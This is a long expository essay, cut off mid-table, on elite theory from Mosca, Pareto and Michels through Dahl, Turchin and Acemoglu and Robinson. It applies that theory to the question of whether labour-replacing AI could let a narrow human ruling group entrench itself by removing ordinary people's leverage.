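# Elite theory and the risk that advanced AI entrenches a narrow ruling group

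## What a ruling elite is and what has held it in check

Elite theory holds that an organised minority governs every society of any size, including democracies. Its scholars study how that minority recruits its members, what restrains it, and how others replace it. Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Robert Michels founded the field in the decades around 1900, largely in reply to the Marxist hope of a classless society, and researchers have since studied the elites of most countries.

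The rulers these writers described all needed many other people to grow the food, pay the taxes, carry the weapons and keep the records, and those people could refuse. Artificial intelligence raises the question of what happens if rulers stop needing them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that if this leverage disappears "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". His argument combines a forecast about machines with a claim about the past, that ordinary people have had a say in government because the economy could not run without them. If that claim is wrong, democracy could survive even if the forecast comes true.

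### Who belongs to the elite

Political scientists mostly use "elite" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where it means the rich, the famous or the highly educated. *Democracy and Elites* (Higley 2006) defines elites as people with the "organized capacity to affect political outcomes regularly and substantially". This includes party leaders, generals, senior officials, media owners and the heads of large trade unions and the biggest firms, but not a celebrated surgeon. Higley reports estimates of about 10,000 such people in the United States, roughly 5,000 in countries such as France, Germany and Australia, and perhaps 2,000 in Denmark or Norway.

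Best and Higley (2018), in *The Palgrave Handbook of Political Elites*, use nearly the same definition but cite a lower American figure of some 6,000 people, who hold about 7,000 top positions and together control more than half of the country's resources. The difference hardly matters here, because on either count the elite is at most one American in thirty thousand.

Scholars have long disagreed about how far these people act together. In the 1960s and 1970s, some saw many competing groups, others saw a single "power elite" of business, government and military leaders, and Marxists saw a ruling class. Surveys of elite attitudes and networks have since shown a more complicated picture than any of these, and Best and Higley concede that no accepted model has replaced them. An elite is the minority whose positions let it shape a society's major decisions regularly and heavily. This definition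 leaves open whether its members are allies or enemies, which matters because rivals inside an elite can restrain one another even where the public cannot.

### Few rulers, long-lasting rulers, unanswerable rulers

Warnings about AI and power often fail to distinguish three conditions that can occur separately: a few people hold power, the same few hold it for a long time, and those who hold it are accountable to nobody.

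Power is normally concentrated in a few hands in every large society, so concentration cannot by itself be the new danger. How long the same people stay in power is a separate question. Elite theorists use Pareto's phrase "circulation of elites" for the replacement of some or all of an elite by outsiders. Circulation can be slow, as when a governing party promotes talented newcomers, or sudden, as in a revolution. But a party that wins every election for thirty years may keep the same people in office even though voters remain free to dismiss them at the next election.

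Conversely, new rulers can take over and remain as unchecked as the old ones. Joseph Mobutu governed Congo from 1965 to 1997, impoverished it, and built a palace in his birthplace with an airport that could take a Concorde. Laurent Kabila then overthrew him, but the country kept declining. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson recount this history and explain that newcomers who take over an unconstrained government inherit its unchecked power, so they have every reason to preserve it.

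A ruling group is entrenched when people outside it can no longer remove it or make it answer to them. The sociologist Paul Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, applies the word more broadly, to any change that opponents will find hard to undo. In this sense, an old-age pension or the rule of law can also become entrenched. Speaking to Paul DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, Starr contrasted this with ordinary politics, in which one government raises a budget, the next cuts it, and the losers can try again later.

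Two of Starr's remarks in that interview bear on AI. The first is that entrenched arrangements are hard to reverse but not permanent. In 1860, American slaveholders had more money invested in human beings than the whole country had invested in railways and manufacturing, and five years later a war had wiped that investment out. The second is that a barrier looks solid only until a determined opponent tests it. This makes entrenchment hard to judge from outside, since a government that lasts may be impossible to remove or may not yet have faced a serious attempt.

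Some writers on AI fear a stronger outcome they call lock-in, in which one set of rulers or values becomes so stable that it could last indefinitely. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that a government run by AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's values after the dictator died. A single power that dominated the world would also have no foreign enemies to bring it down. Nobody has observed lock-in, so the case for it rests on reasoning about which usual causes of downfall would be missing.

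### Inclusive and extractive institutions

Whether a narrow group can keep power depends partly on the rules it governs under. In the nineteenth-century United States, anybody who paid the fee could take out a patent and call on the state to enforce it, and inventors came from a wide range of backgrounds. In Mexico, Carlos Slim made a fortune from Telmex, which held every landline in the country when the government privatised it in 1990 and sold the monopoly intact. Acemoglu and Robinson (2019), in *Rents and Economic Development*, call the open patent system an inclusive economic institution and the telephone monopoly an extractive one. They cite an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that distortions from monopoly power cost Mexico 1.8 per cent of its national income a year between 2005 and 2009. That sum far exceeded Slim's wealth, so the monopoly made the country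 as a whole poorer as well as moving money from many people to one family.

Inclusive institutions are rules that give many people secure rights, access to markets and a share in political power. Extractive institutions let a few take income from the many and keep political power to themselves. According to *Why Nations Fail*, inclusive economic institutions must give a broad part of the population secure property, impartial law, public services that let people compete on equal terms, and the freedom to start a business and choose a career. Barbados in 1680 had well-enforced contracts and busy markets, but its institutions were extractive. Of about 60,000 inhabitants, almost 39,000 were slaves, most of them owned by 175 large sugar planters. Large planters also held 29 of the 40 posts of judge and justice of the peace.

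Acemoglu and Robinson call political institutions extractive unless power is broadly distributed and the state is strong enough to keep order. The label covers both North Korea, where one party holds all the power, and Somalia, where armed clans held one another off and no government could enforce a law. Only the North Korean kind of failure matters for the risk that AI entrenches a ruling group, but a remedy that weakened the state too much would produce the Somali kind.

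Extractive rules tend to last because an elite with political control can write economic rules in its own favour and use the proceeds to pay the soldiers and police who protect that control. Economic and political inclusion do not always occur together. Under the authoritarian presidents Syngman Rhee and Park Chung-Hee, South Korea had private property, markets and fast growth. Acemoglu and Robinson regard such mixtures as unstable and argue that eventually either growth undermines the autocrats or the autocrats stifle growth.

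Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how inclusive rules begin connects the theory to AI. They argue that elites never create such rules willingly, and that the rest of society has to force them to by acting together. They contrast this with the work of Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, who argue that societies open up when elites come to benefit from it. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, anything that weakens the public's ability to use force or pressure removes the cause of inclusive government. On the account of North and his co-authors, inclusive government could survive that loss if elites still benefited from openness in an automated economy, which they might.

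### Power in law and power in fact

Political economists distinguish de jure power, which comes from law and office, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, force or the ability to organise. A citizen's vote is de jure power. Bus drivers have de facto power because they can bring a city to a standstill by striking, although no law gives them a say in its budget. The distinction as now used owes much to *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005), which traces de facto power to two sources. One is money, which can be used to hire armed men or bend existing institutions. The other is a group's success in getting its members to act together when each would rather let others take the risk. Medieval peasants, for example, had no legal power but occasionally managed to revolt.

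In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, political institutions determine who has de jure power, and the distribution of wealth determines who has de facto power. Together, the two kinds of power determine the economic rules, which decide how much a society produces and who will be rich in the next period. The people who hold power now also choose future political institutions. The system tends to reproduce itself, because the powerful keep the institutions that made them powerful and the rich use their wealth to stay rich. In the model, it changes when shocks, such as new technology, alter de facto power. In England, the growth of Atlantic trade and changes in the land market enriched merchants and landowners during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Their de facto power grew, and legal limits on the monarch followed after the Civil War that began in 1642 and the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

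A technology that shifted income from workers to the owners of machines could reverse the same process. Citizens might keep the vote for years while losing the de facto power that once backed it. But Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on wealth because, they say, economists have no satisfactory theory of when groups succeed in acting together. This leaves a gap in the model where ordinary people are strongest, since those with little wealth have mostly had to rely on their numbers.

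### What ordinary people can withhold

Mass leverage is what ordinary people can win from rulers by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience, or by threatening revolt. Each of these restrains rulers differently.

Work checks a ruling elite most visibly through the strike, which deprives employers of output and the treasury of revenue from the first day. 80,000 Hours also notes that healthy and contented people produce more and pay more tax, which gives a government a selfish reason to look after them even when nobody is striking.

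Taxes restrain rulers because they cost less to collect when people consent than when they resist or hide their income, so taxpayers can ask for something in return. But this restraint is limited. Medieval monarchs often seized producers' goods, taxed at whim and defaulted on their debts, even though their subjects then had little reason to invest and their kingdoms stayed poor.

A ruler who needs a mass army has to train and arm many of the people he governs. These soldiers can desert, refuse to fire on a crowd or change sides. A government that wants willing recruits may also have to offer them rights.

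A ruling elite depends on the obedience of unarmed people who carry out its orders, such as clerks, engineers, tax inspectors and judges. They can delay, leak information or resign. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run its business. As 80,000 Hours observes, anyone who organises work on that scale has to persuade the workforce that the undertaking is good or at least tolerable. Seizing a government can take far fewer people. In several coups, a few battalions were enough because they persuaded the rest of the army to stand aside.

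Finally, rulers who think a revolt is likely may make concessions to prevent it. But the threat of revolt rises and falls, and a concession that a government makes out of fear one year may seem unnecessary to it the next.

People can lose one of these forms of leverage and keep another. A government funded by oil can do without most taxpayers and still depend on its soldiers. People gain leverage when rulers need their cooperation and they are able to refuse it. The planters of Barbados depended on slave labour for nearly everything they owned, but they shared no power with the people who did the work, because they also controlled the courts and held the island's eight most senior military posts. AI could therefore weaken people's leverage by making their contribution unnecessary or by making refusal easier to detect and punish.

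### Labour-replacing AI

Labour-replacing AI is AI that does most work more cheaply than people can, using robots where the job requires them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others; a farmhand could learn to operate a factory machine. Amodei expects AI to differ because it increasingly matches the general range of human mental abilities, so it would also be good at the new jobs that displaced workers might otherwise take.

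The words "more cheaply" matter in the definition because, as economists have long pointed out, people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better than they are at everything, provided each side specialises in what it does relatively well. Amodei accepts the principle but doubts that it would protect anyone if AI were thousands of times more productive than humans, since small costs of doing business with humans could then outweigh the gain, and wages might be very low even if trade continued. The wage is what matters for political leverage, because a worker who has a job but whose labour is worth almost nothing has very little to bargain with.

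In late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They are much worse at physical work than at work on a screen, and many organisations have been slow to adopt them. No government could yet staff its ministries, run its economy or fight a war without people.

### Four positions

Views on how AI will affect elite rule fall roughly into four camps. Heirs of Mosca, Pareto and Michels hold that a minority always rules, and that AI will change which minority it is. Others, Amodei among them, believe that ordinary people will lose political power once the economy no longer needs their labour. A third group focuses less on the public than on the ruler's subordinates. Officers and officials have stopped or toppled leaders by refusing to obey, and this group fears that AI will let a leader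 rule without them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree with all three camps in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that elections, property rights and taxation can keep elites in check through the AI transition and long after it. They compare today's warnings with those of Karl Marx, who identified real pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth but predicted a crisis that democratic governments and markets averted. Their opponents can reply that the factories of Marx's time still needed workers.

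That exchange depends on questions of fact. One is whether elites in industrialising countries shared power because they needed workers, because they needed soldiers, or for reasons that had little to do with either. Oil states come close to a natural test, since many of their rulers have gone decades without depending much on taxpayers. How past ruling groups shut out challengers, and why they fell anyway, shows how much AI would have to do to entrench a ruling group. The remaining questions are how much human work AI has taken over so far and how many people control the systems that do it.

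## The view that a minority always rules and AI will change which one

Mosca, Pareto and Michels agreed that a minority always rules, but they traced its power to different sources. Their theories therefore differ on which minority would gain power from AI and which would lose it.

### Mosca on organisation and useful service

Mosca argued that a hundred people acting together can defeat a thousand who have no common plan, because they can deal with the thousand one by one. As a society grows, the majority finds it harder to organise, so the minority's advantage grows too. Mosca thought one-man rule was just as impossible as rule by the people. The American writer James Burnham explained Mosca's reasoning in *The Machiavellians* (1943): a king who got rid of his whole ruling class would have to build another to carry out his orders.

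An organised minority still has to tell others why they should obey. Mosca wrote in *The Ruling Class* (1896, English translation 1939) that every governing class tends to rest its power on "some universal moral principle", which he called its political formula. Hereditary nobles often claimed supernatural ancestors. In Mosca's day, some writers used Darwin to argue that the upper classes had evolved further than the rest. RealClearHistory's *Even Democracy Breeds Power-Hungry Rulers* (2021) gives "the people rule" as the American formula. Mosca believed that people need to feel they are obeying a principle and not just a stronger man, so he did not regard such formulas as mere tricks.

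He expected elections to change little. The winners nearly always had wealth, education or family connections already, and he pointed to the sons, nephews and sons-in-law of members who sat in the English, French and Italian parliaments. Open examinations for public office also favored wealthier families, because most families could not pay for the long preparation.

Mosca argues that a ruling class changes when a society starts to need different abilities. The Roman aristocracy declined once the state could find its generals and governors elsewhere, and the Venetian aristocracy once its nobles stopped commanding the galleys. But power settled in certain families and remained there when farming, religion and learning stayed the same for centuries.

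In Mosca's Europe, people who applied science to war and administration held a strong position, and lawyers held a privileged one. On this view, these professions should lose their place among the rulers if AI takes over their work, and whoever supplies the AI should gain one. Mosca also described how a group can protect a position built on knowledge. The Druids of Gaul knew the Greek alphabet but forbade anyone to write down their sacred literature, so that pupils had to memorise it with enormous effort. A company or ministry that kept the most capable AI systems for its own use would be protecting its position in the same way.

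### Pareto on talent and the nerve to use force

Pareto imagined giving everyone a mark out of ten for skill at whatever they do, regardless of its moral worth. A lawyer without clients gets one, and a swindler who stays out of prison gets eight or more. The top scorers in every field make up the élite, and those among them who influence politics make up the governing élite. Burnham discusses the implications in *The circulation of the élites*, a chapter of *The Machiavellians*. Everyone at the top eventually dies and is replaced, but this matters only if the replacements are a different kind of person.

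If everyone could rise as far as ability allowed, the governing élite would always contain the people best fitted to govern. In practice, parents find places for their children, so weak heirs accumulate inside the élite and able people outside it, until a revolution or a foreign enemy brings the élite down. Burnham's example is Sparta, where the citizen class shut out other classes and declined in numbers and quality. In the fourth century BC, Sparta lost the battle of Leuctra to Thebes, which it had long treated as a second-rate ally.

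Pareto thought a ruling group needed more than talent. He borrowed from Machiavelli the contrast between foxes, who live by their wits and enjoy novelty, and lions, who are loyal to family, church or nation and ready to use force. Wars and revolutions bring lions to power. Peace rewards deal-making, so foxes gradually replace them. After a prosperous period, the foxes face an opponent they are unwilling to fight.

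Pareto imagined a country with two classes. The governing class, A, absorbs all the most intelligent people, so the subject class, B, has almost no hope of winning a contest of intelligence. If A could also command force, he wrote, "the dominion of the A's would be perpetual". He thought this combination rare because people who rely on cunning usually lose the capacity for violence. Courage and force therefore collect in B, but B still needs leaders, and it usually finds them among "dissatisfied A's", members of the élite who have fallen out with the rest.

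### How the German Social Democrats became an oligarchy

Mosca and Pareto mostly wrote about states. Robert Michels, in *Political Parties* (1911), studied organisations that existed to fight oligarchy, above all the German Social Democratic Party. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the party as the first socialist party with a million members. Michels had been an active member from 1902 to 1907.

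The process he described begins with size. Ten thousand members cannot meet to settle every dispute, so they elect delegates, whom they at first control tightly. An Italian league of farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, who needed every member's signature before negotiating over wages. Many early English trade unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. But the work soon involves law, bookkeeping and public speaking, and a member drawn at random may lack these skills, so the organisation looks for skilled people and starts to pay them. From 1906 the German party trained its own officials at a school in Berlin. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to return to manual labour.

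A paid official works all day on matters that members know only from summary reports, and he gets used to deciding them alone. After some years he regards the post as his property. If members object, he can offer to resign, which usually silences them because nobody else knows the job. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after quarrelling with their party over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. Most supporters take no part in running the party. Michels estimated that between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters joined it, and that far fewer came to meetings.

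The leaders also learn to protect one another. In parts of the German party, they took turns nominating each other as delegates to the national congress. They absorbed challengers where they could. When they could not suppress a Young Socialist movement they disliked, they took over its leadership through a committee with four seats each for the party executive, the trade unions and the Young Socialists.

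Michels summed up the argument in the phrase "Who says organization, says oligarchy", which later writers call the iron law of oligarchy. He thought oligarchy arose mainly because members cannot do without their leaders' technical knowledge. But he conceded that members who need leaders can still replace one with another, that education makes people better at supervising those above them, and that prosperous followers control their leaders more closely than poor ones do. He concluded that democracy was the least of evils.

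AI could weaken the mechanism Michels considered most important, members' reliance on their leaders' expertise. A union member who can ask an AI system to go through the accounts, explain the labour law and draft a rival proposal depends less on the general secretary. But the system would not get members to attend meetings. If the leadership chose the system and controlled what information it could access, the secretary would have a new way to manage the members.

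### Burnham and the people who run production

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham argued that rule passes to those who control production, even if others legally own it. Shareholders no longer knew how to run their companies, but managers and engineers did, so he expected managers to displace capitalists much as capitalists had displaced feudal lords. He thought this was already happening in the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and New Deal America.

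In *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, the writer Aaron Renn attributes the rise of managers to the growing size of organisations. Before about 1835 only a handful of organisations employed more than a hundred people. Railways, oil companies and big cities then needed many layers of administrators, and critics of managerial rule never found a way to run such organisations without them. Renn thinks AI may provide one. Uber's drivers already take instructions from an algorithm, and senior executives could direct middle managers in the same way, as a president could the civil service. Renn does not admire managers but suspects that displacing them would be worse, since power would move upwards to billionaires and presidents.

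Burnham was a poor forecaster. George Orwell pointed out in a 1946 essay that Burnham had predicted a German victory in the Second World War and tended to assume that whoever was winning would keep winning. Owners also proved harder to displace than Burnham expected. In the 1980s, American investors bought companies against their managers' wishes and dismissed the managers. Burnham's rule is also hard to apply to AI, because several groups could each claim to control production in practice: the researchers who train the models, the executives who direct them, the owners of the chips and data centres, and the officials who can order a system switched off.

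### Whether evidence could prove the theory wrong

One weakness of elite theory is that it fits almost any society. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto's Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) calls the contemporary United States "a disturbingly neat fit" for Pareto's model. Burnham made a similar claim in 1943, writing that great American fortunes had been getting harder to attain since about the First World War. Pareto's theory holds that an elite that closes itself to newcomers faces revolution or defeat, but the United States suffered neither in the following eighty years. A follower of Pareto can answer that the American elite must have reopened after 1945. Perhaps it did, but if the theory can explain either outcome, it did not predict much.

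The founders' politics have also made readers wary. As Buzaglo recounts in *From Pareto Economics to Pareto Politics to Fascism*, Mussolini gave Pareto a seat in the Italian senate in 1922 and Michels a professorship in 1928, and both men accepted. Mosca did not support fascism but remained a fierce critic of democracy. Natasha Piano argues in *Democratic Elitism* (2025) that later scholars nonetheless misread all three as wanting to reduce democracy to elections to keep the masses out. In her account, they feared rule by the rich and warned that people who expect elections alone to deliver democracy will lose faith in elections.

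The political scientist Robert Dahl made the most influential demand for evidence in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), a reply to American sociologists who claimed that a small elite ran the country or its cities. Dahl argued that anyone who believes this should first say exactly who belongs to the elite, then collect a fair sample of important decisions on which that group disagreed with others, and show that it regularly got its way. When some writers found that the visible leaders were not in charge, they supposed that hidden leaders were. Dahl objected that no evidence could refute such a claim.

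Dahl also distinguished a group's potential for control from its actual power, which depends on unity as well. American generals could have set up a dictatorship if they and their subordinates had all agreed to, but they had not agreed. Similarly, a handful of AI companies might together have the means to dominate a country but compete too bitterly to do so.

Dahl applied his own method to New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961) and found that different people prevailed on redevelopment, schools and party nominations, with the mayor as the main figure common to all three. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected a year later that he had counted only the issues that came up for decision, which misses cases where powerful people keep an issue from coming up. Their objection is sound, but it partly restores the difficulty Dahl complained of, because it is hard to count decisions that were never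 made.

Michels's law is easier to test, because one organisation whose leaders regularly lose office is enough to refute it. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described one in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which organised American printers, had two lasting parties that fought real elections, and members often voted the national officers out. *Union Democracy* explains this using the union's history and interviews with New York printers. Officers earned little more than the people they represented, so a defeated president could return to the print shop without a great fall in income or standing. Printers often worked at night and socialised with one another in clubs and sports teams that the leadership did not control, so an opposition could form there. They were also well paid and highly literate, which agrees with Michels's own remark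 about prosperous followers.

The printers' union shows that oligarchy is a strong tendency rather than a law. It is weaker evidence against the broader theory that a minority always rules, because a few officers still ran the union at any given time. Lipset and his colleagues also doubted that many organisations could reproduce the conditions they had found. As computers took over typesetting, the New York printers agreed in 1974 to let two big newspapers automate freely in exchange for lifetime job guarantees. They got good terms because they bargained while they could still stop the presses. The national union merged into the communications workers' union in 1987. Two-party democracy had kept the union's leaders answerable to its members, but it could not prevent the newspapers from needing those members less.

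The best-known national test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed changes in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people in the middle of the income range and at the ninetieth percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side. Middle-income opinion seemed to influence policy when considered alone, but its estimated effect fell almost to zero in a statistical model that also included affluent opinion and interest groups, whose effects remained large. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent Americans supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported.

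Dahl's test requires cases in which the groups disagree, and critics noticed that there were few. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on roughly nine questions in ten. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Omar Bashir had shown in 2015 that when two groups' opinions move so closely together, a model like Gilens and Page's can badly underestimate the influence of one of them. Gilens and Page replied that counting wins treats a slight disagreement the same as a large one, and that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no power of their own.

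The critics have the stronger argument about the data, which do not show that ordinary Americans have no influence. The data also show little about an elite in Mosca's sense, the few thousand people who hold the top positions. An American household at the ninetieth percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, an income more typical of a dentist married to a teacher than of that elite. But the reply about coincidence matters for AI. Today the dentist and a bus driver both live mainly by working, and they want many of the same things from government. If AI left some people living on the returns from capital and others on public payments, their interests would diverge on many more questions, and policy on those questions would show how much influence the middle had all along.

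### Turchin on AI and surplus graduates

Peter Turchin, who studies political crises through historical statistics, has made the most detailed prediction about AI in this tradition. It depends on his concept of the counter-elite, ambitious and capable people who cannot get elite positions and organise against those who hold them. He uses the term elite overproduction for a society training many more candidates than it has positions.

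Turchin begins with American horses, whose numbers fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them on roads and farms. Horses had no social power, so their disappearance caused no political trouble. American men without college degrees fared better than the horses but worse than other Americans. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, which Turchin, citing economists, attributes more to their loss of bargaining power than to technology. They were angry but lacked leaders and organisation, so they could do little except vote for politicians who attacked the system.

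Turchin expects AI to be more dangerous because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and contacts to organise. Lawyers worry him most. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, as did Lincoln and Gandhi. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries have split into two clusters, with about a quarter of new law graduates earning around $190,000 and about half earning around $60,000. Many in the lower cluster owe $160,000 or more. Turchin also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He predicts a severe shock lasting perhaps a decade, and says that societies in this position have usually ended in revolution, civil war or both.

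Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at the RAND Corporation, takes the argument further in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025). He argues that elites can usually contain public discontent while they are united, but that mass displacement of professionals would divide them. Autocrats can purge or terrorise surplus aspirants, but democracies are less likely to do so, which leaves them with expensive options such as creating state jobs, and these may attract still more aspirants. Heath cites a finding by Turchin and the sociologist Jack Goldstone that about 75 per cent of past societies in this situation suffered some form of political collapse.

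That percentage is only as reliable as the list of cases behind it. Historians record crises more carefully than quiet decades, so a list built from known crises will tend to leave out countries that had too many graduates and stayed calm. Turchin has had one striking success, a 2010 forecast in *Nature* that instability in the United States would rise towards a peak around 2020. But he accepts that the American youth bulge, another source of unrest in his theory, peaked in the late 2010s. The Goldman Sachs figure measures tasks that software might do, and lawyers may keep their jobs even if those tasks change. Turchin also thinks collapse is avoidable. When a reader asked whether a reformer could still win power lawfully in America, he answered that it had happened in the Progressive and New Deal eras.

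His argument depends on displaced professionals keeping the power to organise after they lose their work. This seems likely for some years, since an unemployed lawyer still knows other lawyers, can still write a manifesto and has far more free time. The argument also depends on governments failing to buy these people off. Buying them off may be easier than in the past if AI makes a country much richer, because many frustrated graduates want a comfortable income, but money would not satisfy those who want high political office.

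### An elite that no longer needs recruits

Pareto's reasoning also supports nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that elites decayed because they closed their ranks and filled them with mediocre heirs, and that the remedy was to let in able people from below. An elite that could get its legal advice, military planning and economic management from machines would need such people much less, and could close its ranks without becoming incompetent.

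Mosca noticed that hereditary aristocracies never justified their rule by intelligence alone, because intelligence is the advantage parents are least able to pass on. Ownership of an AI system, however, can be inherited intact. A dull grandson could have advice as good as the founder's, or better, provided he was willing to follow it. Machines might also remove the trade-off Pareto saw between foxes, who rule by cunning, and lions, who rule by force. He believed that a ruling group with both qualities could dominate perpetually, but that such groups are rare because few individuals have both. Nothing suggests that a government would face the same difficulty in combining automated analysis with automated weapons.

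However, recruitment brought talent into Pareto's elites and also took potential leaders away from everyone else, and AI can only supply the talent. An elite that stopped recruiting because it no longer needed the talent would leave more able and resentful people outside. A prudent elite might therefore keep giving titles and salaries to capable outsiders whose work it did not need, only to keep them from leading others. Burnham thought that an elite able and willing to "destroy or to assimilate" all such people was virtually guaranteed against internal revolution.

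The pessimistic inference depends on three further conditions. AI would have to be good at governing, which involves judging people and choosing among aims as well as solving well-defined problems. The elite would have to keep the best systems to itself, because a counter-elite with equally good AI would gain as much talent as the rulers. The rulers would also have to remain united. In Pareto's account, the leaders of revolts were usually dissatisfied members of the governing class, and replacing outside recruits with machines would not remove these insiders' grievances. Rival factions could even become more dangerous to each other if AI let each plan and act without first gathering many supporters.

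The two inferences may describe different periods, in which case they conflict less than they appear to. Turchin is describing a decade or so in which AI displaces professionals but governments still rely on human soldiers, officials and workers. The closed and competent elite would come later, once governments no longer need those people. A turbulent transition could help produce such an elite if frightened rulers used AI to make sure nobody could threaten them again. It could also produce reform, as the unrest before the New Deal did.

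Whether counter-elites would remain dangerous in the later period depends on what their followers could do for them. When asked what brings about change, Turchin replied, "Mass movements + dissident elites". Lenin needed soldiers who would not fire on the crowd, and a union leader needs members who can stop the work by striking. If machines did the work and the fighting, a counter-elite could still gather crowds and, in a democracy, win votes. But a government willing to ignore the vote would lose very little by waiting for the crowds to go home. Turchin's comparison with horses would then count against his own argument, because his displaced lawyers would be leading people with hardly more social power than the horses had.

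Counter-elites could threaten rulers even then. Conspirators inside a palace or an army have often removed rulers without any popular movement, and a few engineers with access to the systems a government ran on might do the same. Mosca would have recognised them as an organised minority. His theory would survive, since elites would go on replacing one another, but the challengers would not need a popular following and would therefore have no reason to promise the public anything.

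## The view that people lose power when their labour is no longer needed

Elites created most of the world's democracies, although democracy takes power away from them. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites did this because they feared strikes, riots or even revolution. Elites share power when repression would do them too much harm and nobody would believe a promise of smaller concessions. Most writers who expect automation to weaken democracy start from this theory or a similar one. The theory's mathematics is simple, and its implications for AI are less one-sided than these writers usually suggest.

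### When a revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson divide society into a rich elite and everyone else, whom they call the poor. The elite makes up a fraction δ of the population and receives a share θ of all income. If average income is ȳ, each poor person receives (1−θ)ȳ/(1−δ). A successful revolt lets the poor take everything but destroys a fraction μ of the economy, so each of them ends up with (1−μ)ȳ/(1−δ). Revolt therefore makes the poor better off when the elite's share of income is larger than the share the revolt would destroy (θ > μ).

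Suppose the elite is a tenth of the population and receives half of all income, and average income is $90,000 a year. Each member of the elite then has $450,000 and each poor person $50,000. If a revolt would destroy 40 per cent of the economy and leave the rest to the poor, each poor person would have $60,000 afterwards, so the poor would gain by revolting. The elite can prevent this by giving some income away. If taxation causes no waste, it has to give up 10 per cent of national income, which is its share of income (θ) minus the share of the economy a revolt would destroy (μ). This raises every poor person's income to $60,000. People with no vote can get this much from their rulers because they could revolt.

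They also have to organise, although each would rather leave the risk to others. Revolutionaries often deal with this by reserving rewards for those who take part. The Viet Minh, who fought French rule in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who helped them, although the communist leadership would have preferred collective farms. Land suits this purpose because a movement can divide it into plots, whereas a data centre would be much harder to share out.

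Acemoglu and Robinson discuss this difficulty at length but then set it aside. They let μ stand loosely for the difficulty of organising as well as for physical damage, treat the poor as a single player, and assume that every revolt succeeds. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea*, objects that they infer what a group will do from what would benefit it. The objection is fair, because North Koreans might gain a great deal from a revolt that none of them can safely begin. The condition θ > μ shows when people would be better off after a revolt, but not that they will attempt one.

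### Why elites concede the vote, and why they take it back

A transfer of income prevents revolt only if people expect it to continue. They have reason to doubt that it will, because the chance to revolt comes and goes with wars, harvest failures and depressions, and few movements can keep crowds in the streets for long. The elite can cancel the transfer once the threat has passed, so it cannot make a believable promise to keep sharing, which is known as the commitment problem.

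In the example above, suppose people can threaten the elite only one year in five. The elite offers to raise their incomes to $60,000 this year, but they expect to fall back to $50,000 for the following four. That averages $52,000 a year, whereas a revolt would give them $60,000 every year. To match what a revolt would give them, the elite would have to pay each of them $100,000 in the year of danger, which would use up the entire national income.

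The vote solves this problem because it lets people set taxes even in years when they pose no threat of revolution. An elite can still abolish elections, but this is harder than cancelling a payment, since by then people have parties and a parliament and are used to taking part in politics. Earl Grey, who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said he wanted to prevent the necessity of revolution.

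Democracy in turn gives the elite a motive for a coup. If voters set a tax of 30 per cent and share the proceeds equally, someone with $450,000 pays $135,000 and gets back $27,000, a net loss of $108,000. The elite gains from a coup if the taxes it would escape exceed its losses from fighting, strikes and lost production. Voters can offer to cut taxes, but an elite that can seize power only this year has no more reason to trust them than the crowd had to trust the elite. Countries can therefore swing between democracy and elite rule, as Argentina did for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) that very unequal societies are the least likely to settle into democracy.

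### What automation does to the calculation

Automation would probably change both θ and μ. The elite's share of income (θ) rises if income moves from workers to the owners of machines. The cost of revolt (μ) rises if governments acquire automated surveillance and weapons. The three cases below keep the elite at a tenth of the population and average income at $90,000.

| Case | Elite's share of income (θ) | Share a revolt destroys (μ) | Poor person's income now | Income after revolt | Does revolt pay? |
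|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.5 | 0.4 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Automated work and automated force | 0.9 | 0.95 | $10,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Automated work, less automated force | 0.9 | 0.6 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

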